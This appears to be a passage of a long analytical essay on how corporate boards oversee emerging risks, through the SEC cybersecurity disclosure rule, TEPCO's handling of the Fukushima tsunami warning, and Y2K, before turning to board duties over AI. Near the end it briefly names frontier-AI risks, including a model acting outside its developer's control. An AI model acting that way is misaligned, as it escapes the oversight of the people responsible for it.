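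That could mean that serious attacks are uncommon, or that companies set a high bar for calling an attack material. Companies may also not have found some of the attacks yet, since hackers can go unnoticed for years, as they did at Starwood. The filings don't show which of these explanations apply, because a company that decides an attack isn't material doesn't have to publish its reasons.

### Why investors barely reacted

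Supporters of the rule expected investors to use the yearly cybersecurity sections to tell well-run companies from badly run ones. Haapamäki and Sihvonen tested this on 1,204 of the annual reports, leaving out companies with very cheap shares and reports published too close to an earnings announcement. They measured how far the share price moved, in either direction, over the three days around each report, and how heavily the shares traded. Neither was clearly connected to how long, specific or redundant the section was. This held for companies with and without an earlier attack, and for industries with high and low cyber risk.

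This test compares companies with one another, so it would have found no difference if investors had learned something equally useful from every company's section. It shows that investors didn't reward better-looking text, but it can't show that they learned nothing from the disclosures the rule required.

Two further tests looked for signs of attention. The first followed 345 companies that discussed cybersecurity on earnings calls in 2023 or 2024, and compared US companies with foreign ones that the rule didn't cover. The topic became slightly more prominent at the US companies, but the difference could easily be chance. The second counted downloads of corrected annual reports. Corrections that added a missing cybersecurity section got about 25 percent more downloads than expected based on other corrections. But there were only 11 of them, and a rough calculation from the published figures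 gives a range from 14 percent fewer downloads to about 80 percent more, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Investors do react to attacks. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite a review of 45 studies, which found that the share price fell significantly in about three-quarters of cases. They think investors may get their news from incident reports and use the yearly section only to confirm what they already know, though they can't rule out that investors find it useless. Investors may also care less than outsiders would like, since when a software company is hacked, much of the harm falls on its customers.

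The yearly section could affect boards even if no investor reads it. If a draft says that a committee receives regular reports on cybersecurity, and a director notices that the last one came fourteen months ago, the company has to change the sentence or schedule a report, since a false statement could get it sued. Haapamäki and Sihvonen also interviewed four experts, who thought the rule was mainly useful inside companies, because it led to formal documents and clearer accountability to the board. Three of the four came from the cybersecurity industry, which benefits when companies take the subject seriously.

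So far, there is strong evidence that the rule changed what companies write, but little evidence that it changed what boards do. Haapamäki and Sihvonen had only one year of reports, and they did not measure whether boards discussed cybersecurity more often or spent more on it after the rule, or whether their companies suffered fewer attacks. They leave the effect on later attacks to future research.

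### The campaign to repeal the rule

The rule may not last long enough for anyone to find out. In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on cutting back Regulation S-K, the set of disclosure rules that includes the yearly cybersecurity requirement. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) said the aim was to focus on material information and "avoid compelling the disclosure of immaterial information". Five banking and securities trade groups had already petitioned the SEC in 2025 to drop the incident-reporting requirement. In April 2026 ICBA, a community bank group, and others sent a joint letter asking the SEC to rescind the yearly requirement as well (ICBA, 2026).

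The trade groups argue that a public report shows other attackers which companies are vulnerable, and that banks already report attacks privately to their regulators. Their petition mentions a ransomware gang that reported its own victim to the SEC to pressure it to pay. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replies that the rule doesn't require a company to reveal how the attackers got in. But even a report with no technical detail reveals that a company is in trouble, which is what worries the banks. American Banker also cites research that found AI to be of limited help to hackers. That research dates from 2024 and January 2025, and AI has improved far too much since then for it to settle the argument, but Dalton's point doesn't depend on how good the hackers' tools are.

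SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda wants a simpler yearly section, to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", as quoted in BCLP's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. When the SEC first proposed the rule, some industry groups similarly warned that companies would model their security on its list of topics even when something else might suit them better. These critics and the rule's supporters agree that describing a practice in public can change it, but they disagree about whether an agency responsible for informing investors should cause that change.

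The rule was still in force when American Banker described the dispute in June 2026. By then the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters on its wider review. Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform* reports that Atkins highlighted a suggestion to let companies leave out anything immaterial, even if a rule specifically requires it. A company could then decide that its board's oversight of cybersecurity didn't matter to investors and omit it, citing the weak market reaction as support. The SEC's November 2026 proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, would change the rules on executives' pay but not the cybersecurity section.

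### AI has no rule of its own

Companies already have to disclose material AI risks, because the general rules cover material risks of every kind, but no SEC rule requires them to disclose how the board oversees AI. In late 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee tried to change this. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025) reports that the committee's draft recommendation drew partly on a 2024 report by the accounting firm Deloitte and a business school at the University of Southern California.

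The draft made three requests, which PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025) summarises. Companies would:

- adopt a definition of artificial intelligence
- disclose how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does
- report how they are using AI and, if material, its effects on their operations and on consumers.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee saw a "lack of consistency" in what companies were disclosing about AI and thought this made companies hard to compare, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It proposed fitting the new guidance into existing disclosure requirements. The draft text, quoted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, lists the requirements on a company's business, legal proceedings,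 cybersecurity and management's discussion of results. Only the cybersecurity requirement was written specifically to get companies to disclose what their boards do about a technological risk, and the committee's proposal will lose that if the SEC cuts the requirement back.

The committee adopted the recommendation on December 4, 2025, by a vote of 14 to 2 with two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). The committee can only advise, and Atkins rejected the idea the same day. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that he argued companies already have to disclose the information if it's material. Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* quotes him as saying "I believe that investors can rely on our current principles-based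 rules".

Atkins has a reasonable case. The cybersecurity rule produced thousands of sections that could be summarized in less than half their length, and investors didn't respond to the differences between them. An AI rule might have the same result. It could also make AI disclosures less informative, as seems to have happened with cyber risk after 2011. Companies now have some choice about whether to mention AI, so those that do may have a reason.

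On the other hand, the SEC relied on general rules and guidance for cybersecurity from 2011 to 2023 and then decided that they hadn't worked. The sentence counts support that decision on board oversight, since companies wrote almost nothing about it in their risk sections until a rule required it. General rules may well be enough to help investors price shares, but they are unlikely to show the public whether directors are paying attention to a new threat.

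The recommendation has its own weakness: if each company chooses its own definition of AI, readers can understand a single report better but still can't compare two of them. One company might count a statistical model that its bank has used to detect fraud for twenty years, while another might count only chatbots. The same problem affects any count of companies that name AI as a risk, because the total will grow as the word becomes more fashionable, even if nothing else changes.

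These disclosures would also reveal little about the threats that most worry people who study AI risk. Materiality depends on what matters to shareholders, so harm to outsiders counts only if it also hurts the company. And a company that has never sold securities to the public usually doesn't file an annual report.

### What a gap between naming a risk and overseeing it can mean

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 companies name AI as a material risk in their annual reports, but only 30 describe how the board oversees it. The other 70 boards may be neglecting a risk that their own companies consider serious. But lawyers may have listed AI as a precaution, in which case some of those boards may have little to oversee. Or the boards may be overseeing AI without the company writing about it.

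Some companies may have board oversight but not describe it in their reports. If 30 of 100 companies describe oversight, the number that have it could be 30 if every company with oversight describes it, 60 if half do, or 100 if three in ten do. The reports don't show which is right.

When no rule requires companies to describe their board's role in overseeing a risk, silence about it is weak evidence of neglect. Companies wrote so little about board oversight of cybersecurity in their 2023 risk sections that a reader might have thought hardly any boards provided it. A year later, all 97 of the very large companies that Gibson Dunn surveyed reported that their board or one of its committees received reports on cyber risk. It's unlikely that most had only just started. Some companies had probably also described their boards' role in documents that the sentence counts exclude, such as those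 sent to shareholders before a vote.

The disclosures don't include when each board began overseeing cybersecurity, so readers can't use them to tell boards that already did this work from boards that started because of the rule. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, and the first reports covered financial years ending on or after December 15. That left almost five months, plenty of time to give a committee responsibility for cybersecurity and arrange a presentation. Board minutes from before July 2023 could show which boards were already doing the work.

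There is decent evidence that legal caution shapes what companies write. The hedges that Gibson Dunn found are one sign. Haapamäki and Sihvonen also cite research finding that courts and regulators were less likely to fault long, standardised risk disclosures, which gives lawyers a reason to list every risk they can think of. In their own data, companies whose earlier annual reports contained more legal language wrote shorter and less specific cybersecurity sections. They interpret this as companies cutting detail to protect themselves from lawsuits.

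The effect was very small, though. A company whose use of legal language was one standard deviation above average wrote about 2 percent less, or 17 fewer words in a typical section. Companies also have an honest reason to be vague, because details about their defences could help an attacker. Even if lawyers wrote every word, that wouldn't show that the board was doing its job, because a company can describe a real risk in cautious boilerplate while its directors ignore it.

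Company disclosures can't confirm or rule out the remaining explanation, that boards underreact. A company will almost never write that its directors heard a sound warning and gave it too little weight, and the directors may not know that they did. At best, the reports show whether a company has a committee and a reporting schedule, and Boeing had both before the door plug blew out.

Companies could disclose facts that are harder to cover with standard wording, such as the date the full board last discussed the risk, the number of serious warnings that reached it during the year, and any decision it changed as a result. Boards could still hold a meeting just to have a date to report. But in 2020 SolarWinds would have had no date to give for a discussion by the full board, even though it could truthfully have written that two committees oversaw cybersecurity and that managers had briefed one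 of them.

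## How Tokyo Electric's directors treated a disputed tsunami estimate

In June 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) spent over 90 minutes briefing one of its directors and told him that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Unlike most of the warnings at Boeing and SolarWinds, this one got past managers to a director. But it relied on a forecast of a kind of earthquake that had no known precedent off Fukushima, and seismologists disagreed about that forecast. Less than three years later, a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

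Shareholders brought a derivative suit against five former executives who had sat on the board. Directors in Japan can owe their company damages for carelessness, so the judges had to decide whether the warning was credible enough to require action. Delaware's judges can usually avoid that question because they look for bad faith. Most of the known facts come from the Tokyo District Court's judgment, published by Courts of Japan (2022), and from the Tokyo High Court's later corrections to it.

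### A forecast without a precedent

After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the Japanese government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion to produce a single official view of earthquake risk. In July 2002 its seismologists published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, where one plate of the earth's crust slides under another off the east coast. They counted three earthquakes in 400 years that had caused unusually large tsunamis, all of them north or south of Fukushima. But the plates meet in much the same way all along the trench, so the seismologists concluded that such an earthquake, of about magnitude 8, could happen anywhere on it.

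Three earthquakes in 400 years is an average of 0.225 every 30 years. If they occur randomly at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 percent. For any particular stretch of about 200 kilometres, the seismologists estimated the chance at about 6 percent.

There were good reasons to doubt this. Some researchers thought that loose sediment, which is plentiful only at the northern end of the trench, helped to cause these tsunamis. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office would have preferred not to publish the assessment, and got a caution about the thin data added to its preface. In 2003 the Headquarters itself gave the location and the probability a grade of C, or "somewhat low", the third of four grades. The grade describes the quality of the data, and with so few earthquakes on record, the true chance could be higher or lower than 6 percent.

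### Who heard about the 15.7 metres

TEPCO had assumed the sea would never reach the plant's main buildings. The buildings at the four reactors that later lost power stood 10 metres above the local reference level. Their power equipment was on the ground floor or in basements, behind doors and vents that weren't watertight. Water even slightly above 10 metres could cut off all power and lead to a meltdown.

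In 2006 the nuclear regulator told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's engineers expected the regulator's reviewers to insist that they use the 2002 assessment, so they asked a subsidiary to model an 1896 earthquake as if it had happened off Fukushima and calculate the highest tsunami that could reach the plant. In March 2008 the subsidiary reported a height of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

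Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division and a new member of the board, heard the tsunami estimate on June 10. The engineers admitted they had no seismological grounds for using the 1896 model off Fukushima, but said they couldn't scientifically rule out the official forecast. Muto told them to look into lowering the water level, protecting equipment and getting permits for an offshore breakwater.

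The engineers returned on July 31 and reported that offshore defences would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years, or seven if they needed an environmental review. Muto listened in silence, then said he wanted outside experts to check the assumed earthquake. One engineer later said he had felt the strength drain out of him. TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose existing method for estimating tsunamis included no such earthquake off Fukushima, to do a study that would take about three years. Until then, TEPCO would use the existing method for its safety review. It would build defences later if the society concluded they were needed.

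Muto told Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division, who remarked that now the issue was tsunamis and gave no instructions. In February 2009 a department head told a meeting of top executives that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres could come. Nobody asked him what the figure was based on. Tsunehisa Katsumata and Masataka Shimizu, later defendants along with Muto and Takekuro, were at the meeting.

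### Research or delay?

Muto had some grounds for his request. The assessment was six years old, experts were divided, and a study might have shown that smaller defences would be enough. He also said in advance what TEPCO would do with the result, which many people don't do when they postpone a decision.

But his engineers didn't expect the study to remove the problem. In August they told other power companies that nobody had the data to refute the assessment. That month the subsidiary also tried a different model, based on a 1677 earthquake, which the engineers had hoped would lower the estimate, and got 13.6 metres. In September they told managers at the plant that tsunami defences were unavoidable, and collected the papers afterwards. So the study could change how large the defences had to be, but the plant would probably need them anyway.

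The District Court found that the engineers' manager saw the decision as a way to buy time. He had asked colleagues in an email whether a study could really buy time when there was also firmer evidence of a great tsunami in 869. The High Court removed part of this passage when it adopted the lower court's findings. The District Court also found that he had mentioned a financial worry to other companies, which was that TEPCO already had another nuclear plant out of action and could hardly afford to lose Fukushima as well.

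In October 2008 TEPCO explained its plan to four members of the society's tsunami committee, and all four accepted it. One thought the official forecast was rather excessive for a safety review. Their agreement is evidence in Muto's favour, but the committee's head also urged TEPCO to make sure it always had cooling water and that flooding could never damage the control systems. When the tsunami came, TEPCO had done nothing to protect the main buildings from water above 10 metres.

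The society didn't expect to finish revising its method until October 2012. On March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami, an engineer emailed Muto about a meeting with the regulator, whose officials had warned that TEPCO could fail its review if the new method came out before the defences were ready.

### An award of 13 trillion yen and its reversal

In July 2022 the District Court ordered Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. This covered 1.6 trillion yen to deal with the wrecked plant, 7.1 trillion to compensate victims and 4.6 trillion for decontamination. The D&O Diary (2022), which covers directors' liability, called it the largest outcome of its type that its author had seen. The fifth defendant owed nothing, having joined the board in 2010, too late to have prevented the accident.

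The judges accepted that directors can't act on every scientific paper, because money is limited and unnecessary equipment can make a plant less safe. But nobody can run experiments on great earthquakes, and the historical record is short, so experts will always disagree about the newest findings. The court therefore required directors to act on a forecast if a substantial number of qualified experts had seriously examined the question, for instance in a public body, and agreed on a conclusion, unless that conclusion was plainly unreasonable.

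The 2002 assessment met this standard. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) quotes the court as finding "a considerable scientific reliability" in it. The defendants had argued for a stricter test, which required experts to agree on the danger and be able to say where and how often it would strike. The judges replied that this test would let a company ignore a danger that many experts recognised, just because nobody could locate it precisely.

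The High Court threw out the award on June 6, 2025. In its judgment, also published by Courts of Japan, it agreed that the directors needed to foresee only a tsunami slightly above 10 metres. It reasoned that if such a tsunami could come at any time, the directors would have had to shut the plant down, because they couldn't keep running it for years while they built defences. The court therefore required evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown, even to people who cared mostly about the supply of electricity.

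The High Court thought the evidence fell well short of that. Its reasons are also the best case for the directors:

- The seismologists gave little positive evidence for their forecast and graded it C themselves.
- The government's disaster council and Fukushima prefecture both left such an earthquake out of their planning.
- The regulator had not required TEPCO to act on the assessment.
- Other power companies and the academics TEPCO consulted accepted its plan, and none of them suggested a shutdown in the meantime.
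- Even the engineers who wanted defences didn't think a tsunami was imminent. They mainly wanted to pass the safety review.

The regulator's silence is weaker evidence than it looks. In August 2002, its officials asked TEPCO to calculate the effect of the assessment. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the company later said it would cover the subject in its research on tsunami probabilities. The officials did not object, but this was more than five years before anyone had calculated the 15.7-metre estimate.

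Experts did disagree, though it's easy to overstate how much. In a 2008 survey, eight seismologists divided their confidence among three views. On average, they gave 33 percent to the view that these earthquakes happen only where they had happened before, 29 percent to the view that they can happen anywhere but are weaker in the south, and 39 percent to the view that they can happen anywhere at full strength. The High Court saw substantial support for the first view in these figures, but the seismologists gave about two-thirds of their confidence to the other two, under which an earthquake of this kind was possible off Fukushima.

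In a separate criminal case, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025, according to *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. In the shareholders' suit, one plaintiff promised to take the case to the Supreme Court (Arab News Japan, 2025), but no ruling from that court had been reported by early December 2026.

### How reliable a forecast has to be

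The District Court's test depends mostly on who made the forecast and how. The High Court rightly considered the cost of acting on the forecast, but it asked whether the evidence justified the most expensive response, and cheaper responses need less evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much less. Suppose that a disaster costs 13.3 trillion yen, the amount of the award, and that any construction lasts 20 years. Accepting the estimate would have meant shutting both Fukushima plants, which generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Fuel for other power stations cost at least 6 yen more per kilowatt-hour, so a shutdown would have cost at least 400 billion yen a year. The 50 billion yen for sea defences is a guess within the engineers' range, and the figures for watertight buildings are invented.

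| Response | Cost per year | Yearly chance of disaster at which it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shut both plants | 400 billion yen | 1 in 33 |
| Build sea defences for 50 billion yen | 2.5 billion yen | 1 in 5,300 |
| Make buildings watertight for 5 billion yen, which halves the risk | 0.25 billion yen | 1 in 27,000 |

The official forecast was a 6 percent chance of the earthquake in 30 years, or about 1 in 500 a year. Not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant, because the 15.7-metre estimate was a worst case. The engineers also showed Muto a chart from an unfinished method of calculating the odds. The District Court read it as showing a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 for a tsunami above 10 metres.

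None of these figures comes near to justifying a shutdown. The case for sea defences depends on which figure is right, while watertight buildings pay for themselves over a wider range. (Counting harm that money can't repair would strengthen the case for all three.)

If the yearly chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000, running the plant unprotected for three years had an expected cost of about 4 billion yen. Accepting that cost could be reasonable if a study done in that time had a good chance of saving 50 billion yen on unnecessary defences. But a meltdown couldn't be undone, and TEPCO could have started on cheaper protection during the study and lost little if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

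The High Court rejected watertight buildings as a solution. The industry's practice was to keep the sea off the site first, and the judges didn't believe that anyone before 2011 would have relied on doors alone against water several metres deep. Doors may well look like a more obvious choice in hindsight than they were at the time. Still, slides TEPCO prepared for its executives in February 2008 included a proposal to look into better door seals and stronger buildings, though for a smaller tsunami.

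Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant further down the coast, went along with TEPCO's plan for the safety review but also took partial measures. By September 2009 it had built an embankment and fitted waterproof doors and barriers. The High Court pointed out that the doors weren't fully watertight and that expecting a disaster wasn't the company's reason for acting. The case therefore shows that a company can take precautions against a forecast it doesn't fully believe.

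It's less certain that partial measures would have prevented the Fukushima accident. Sea defences ordered in July 2008 would not have been ready until 2012. The District Court closely examined whether TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in time, and thought it highly probable that prompt orders would have prevented the accident. But the estimate came close to the real tsunami's height partly by luck, because the 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9, far larger than the one in the assessment. In a 2024 case about the government's liability, summarised by Japan's Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo High Court found no proof that an order from the regulator would have prevented the accident.

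The High Court cleared the directors, but it wrote that now that the accident has happened, directors of nuclear companies should face a stricter duty and should have to act on less concrete evidence. By this reasoning, directors whose companies face a new kind of threat would still be held to the more lenient standard, because that threat has not yet caused a disaster.

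## The year 2000 date problem, a technical threat that boards acted on

In the late 1990s, American businesses and government agencies spent about $100 billion fixing the year 2000 date problem in their computers before it could do serious harm. This is the strongest counterexample to the claim that boards discount warnings about new technical threats. But programmers had been warning about the problem for decades by then, and people still argue about how much of the money was wasted.

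### Two missing digits

Memory was expensive in early computers, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. This worked until a calculation crossed into the next century. Suppose a program works out a bond's term by subtracting the year of issue from the year it matures. For a bond that runs from 1985 to 1995, it calculates 95 − 85 and gets 10 years. If the bond matures in 2005 instead, it calculates 05 − 85 and gets −80. It might then reject the bond, get the interest wrong or crash. From January 1, 2000, any program that compared the current date with an earlier one could make the same mistake.

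Programmers knew how to fix this. The thorough way was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper way, called windowing, kept two digits and added a pivot year, as the FDIC's *Interagency Statement on Year 2000 Business Risk* explains. With a pivot of 50, a program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, so it correctly calculates 20 years for the bond. The hard part was finding every date in millions of lines of old code, then testing the repaired systems with those of other companies.

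Bob Bemer, an American programmer, noticed the problem in 1958 and tried for the next twenty years to interest other programmers, IBM and the US government, with little success. Peter de Jager, later a well-known campaigner on it, recalled that when he raised it on his first day as an IBM operator in 1977, managers told him to relax because nothing would happen for another 23 years. Their answer was reasonable because most people expected the programs to be scrapped long before then. But many stayed in use, and programmers kept writing two-digit years. Brokerages started work on the problem earlier than most because they already handled bonds that matured after 2000, and by 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had reportedly spent more than $20 million on it.

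Most large companies waited until the mid-1990s to act. According to a Commerce Department report, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), US spending on the problem began as early as 1995 and peaked at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that by the time politicians took notice in the late 1990s, it was too late for a cheap repair.

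### Regulators write to the board

US bank regulators first alerted banks to the problem in June 1996. The following May they sent chief executives a timetable in *Year 2000 Project Management Awareness* (1997), issued through their joint council, the FFIEC. Banks had to identify their most important programs by the end of September 1997 and largely finish repairing them by December 31, 1998, which left a year for testing. The regulators planned to review every bank by mid-1998.

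In December 1997 they wrote again, and this time they addressed the letter to boards of directors as well. They were concerned that many banks saw the date problem as a matter for the computer department. They expected the following:

- Managers would report to the board at least every quarter, and immediately if the project missed a critical target.
- Where a bank repaired its own programs, the reports would give the number of critical programs at each stage of repair.
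- The bank would have a backup plan for each critical supplier, and a date for switching to it.
- The minutes would record any important action the board took, and examiners could read the reports.

A bank that did too little risked fines, a worse rating and the refusal of some applications to its regulator.

Examiners would ask for a bank's reports on the date problem, so its directors couldn't go a year without hearing about it, as Blue Bell's directors could with listeria without anyone outside the company noticing. The reports also contained counts and deadlines, which directors could use without understanding the code. For example, a director could tell that the bank was in trouble if 40 of its 200 critical programs still needed repairs a month before the deadline.

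Bank regulators also put pressure on companies they didn't supervise. They told banks to check whether large corporate borrowers were preparing for the date problem, and suggested addressing it in loan agreements.

In the SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 5* (1998), first issued in October 1997 and revised the next January, its staff told listed companies to decide whether the problem was material without counting their plans to fix it. A company that hadn't yet assessed the problem had to disclose that. In July 1998 the commissioners issued more detailed guidance, the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), and asked companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and backup plans. They also suggested answering questions such as "will we be ready?" in the kind of plain English that managers use with a board. The SEC's chairman,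 Arthur Levitt, wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies to draw their attention to the guidance, according to the SEC's *Chairman Levitt Sends Letter to Public Companies re Year 2000 Disclosure* (1998).

Only 10 percent of the annual reports filed in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", compared with 70 percent after the January 1998 revision. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway as the date approached. A mention of the problem, like the sections companies wrote under the 2023 cybersecurity rule, also doesn't show that a board did anything. The SEC's staff reviewed 1,023 companies' disclosures and found that many gave too little detail.

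There is less evidence that auditors and insurers influenced boards. The Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Urges Year 2000 Disclosure* (1998) passed the SEC's demands on to accountants. In July 1996 a standards group may even have discouraged repairs by ruling that companies must deduct the cost from profits immediately rather than over several years. A 1997 Senate bill would have made companies disclose whether they were insured against liability over the date problem, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The SEC let companies offset potential losses with insurance only if the policy was written specifically for the date problem and covered all the risks. After the date had passed, some companies sued their insurers to recover repair costs, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*.

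Fear of lawsuits gave companies a reason to repair their systems, but it also made them reluctant to tell each other what they had found. The U.S. Congress tried to solve this in October 1998 with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*. If a company labelled a written statement as a readiness disclosure, people suing it generally couldn't use the statement to prove that its contents were true. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the company had at least been reckless about its accuracy. The act also let competitors work together on repairs without breaking antitrust law. It didn't protect SEC filings in securities suits or restrict lawsuits by regulators. A bill in the Alaska Legislature proposed to shield businesses and their directors from some claims for damages.

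Before the date problem was due to cause damage, Congress reduced the fear of speaking candidly about it. The SEC's later suit against SolarWinds' security chief raised a similar fear.

It's hard to say how much difference all this made. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem credits its letters to companies with helping to move responsibility from technicians to top management, but it was judging its own work. Some companies were already spending money on the problem in 1995, before the regulators' first alert to banks. Brown and Campbell emphasise ordinary business reasons, since a company whose critical systems failed would lose money in a competitive market.

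### The argument over waste

Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. Brown and Campbell estimated the US cost at $100 billion, or about $365 per resident. Two research firms put it higher, at $134 billion and at $150 to $225 billion. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reports that John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, estimated worldwide spending at $200 billion. A *Newsweek* journalist put it at $500 billion. Bell Atlantic, a telephone company, spent close to $400 million and found serious faults in testing (Nextgov, 1999). Some of this money bought new systems that companies would have needed within a few years anyway.

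When the date came, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a US spy satellite system worked poorly for a while. The Senate committee found no serious disruption and concluded that the spending had been necessary.

Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the threat in 1999, thinks most of the money was wasted. His best evidence is that hardly any of those who did little to prepare had trouble. Italy's official coordinating body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. Many schools and small businesses in other countries also did little. He argues that most organisations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it ("fix on failure"), except for the few systems that could never stop.

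Defenders of the spending have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that countries such as Russia depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this may explain very poor countries, but not Italy. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* points out that the widely quoted £1.6 million for Italian government spending covered only the coordinating body's running costs. The Senate committee adds that late starters borrowed American tools and experience, that multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad, and that some organisations simply set their clocks back. Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia didn't copy Italy. Somebody had to develop the tools before others could borrow them, but that doesn't explain why so many organisations had to start early.

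These replies weaken the comparison with Italy but do little to explain the small businesses. The defenders also have to explain a large error about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 indicated a failure rate of 0.001 percent, or one chip in 100,000 instead of two or three thousand.

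Boards approved most of the spending before they had those test results, so it would be unfair to judge them by the results. Suppose checking and repairing a system costs $2 million. If the system handles a bank's payments and a failure would cost $200 million, the repair is worth buying when it lowers the chance of failure by more than 1 percentage point. If the system only prints an internal report and a failure would cost $100,000, the bank should wait.

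Quiggin and the defenders could probably agree on both cases. They disagree about how much of the money was spent on systems of the second kind, and no government did a serious study to find out. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin describes serving on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports. None of its systems relied on correct dates, but the official advice extended to checking the microwave ovens. He had some success in persuading the body to put more of its effort into general risk management.

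He also argues that the evidence was good enough by early 1999 to justify waiting. Many organisations had financial years that ran into 2000, and their systems were still working. But banks were supposed to have largely finished their critical repairs by the end of 1998, so the lack of trouble partly reflected work already done. Americans had also spent most of the money by then. At $30 billion a year, even stopping all work on January 1, 1999 would have saved less than a third of the total.

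Quiggin's explanation for the spending is more persuasive. Someone who argued for waiting would get little credit if he was right and a lot of blame if anything failed, while advocates of repairs could say afterwards that the repairs had worked, whatever happened. The risk of lawsuits made this imbalance worse, especially in the United States. People had also predicted failures for January 1 and September 9, 1999, but few of those people became less worried when both dates passed quietly. So some boards may have given too little weight to reassuring evidence, rather than to warnings. The case shows that boards can act on a technical threat before it does much harm, but it isn't good evidence that they weighed the threat accurately.

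### Why boards acted this time

Five conditions made this warning unusually hard to discount, though most of them already existed when companies were ignoring it.

| Condition | In 1985 | In 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Yes, 15 years away | Yes, less than two years away |
| A fault that staff could demonstrate | Yes | Yes, and many companies had already had failures |
| A known repair | Yes | Yes |
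| The same exposure for every rival | Yes | Yes |
| Regulators who asked the board directly | No | Yes, for banks |

Because the date was fixed, boards couldn't postpone the question indefinitely. Directors also had no reason to relax after a quiet year, because getting through 1997 was little evidence that their systems would work in 2000. With most other risks, every year without an accident makes people feel safer.

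Staff could demonstrate the fault by setting a test computer's clock forward, so directors, unlike Tokyo Electric's, didn't have to choose between experts. In a 1998 trade association survey cited by the SEC, 44 percent of responding companies had already had disruptions. The repair was known, so boards had something definite to approve. Because every rival had the same problem, a company that paid for repairs didn't fall behind. Brown and Campbell expected companies in industries with only a few large competitors to watch and copy one another.

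Those four conditions weren't enough in 1985, when the date was far away. By 1995 it was close enough for some companies to start work without any pressure from regulators. Regulators probably increased the effort and made boards follow it more closely. Brown and Campbell's report lists finance, energy, telecommunications and transport among the best-prepared industries, and education, health care and small businesses among the least prepared. Italy faced the same problem but had little official pressure until 1999, and it did less. But banks and telephone companies also had more to lose from a failure than schools did, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of regulators from the size of the risk.

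## What laws, pledges and safety frameworks ask of AI companies' boards

No Delaware court has yet decided whether directors can breach their oversight duty by neglecting AI risks, although shareholders have begun to sue. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, knew of no such ruling in May 2026. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported no final decision in June, and nobody seems to have reported one since.

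In August an Apple shareholder accused the company's executives and directors of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop its AI services (Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). In November an Alphabet shareholder sued Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and 12 others, accusing the board of ignoring warning signs that Google was illegally training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). The shareholder also connects these risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*).

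Both suits allege that the companies broke existing laws. Even if the suits succeed, they won't settle whether a board must watch for the severe risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside its developer's control.

### Would a claim about AI safety succeed?

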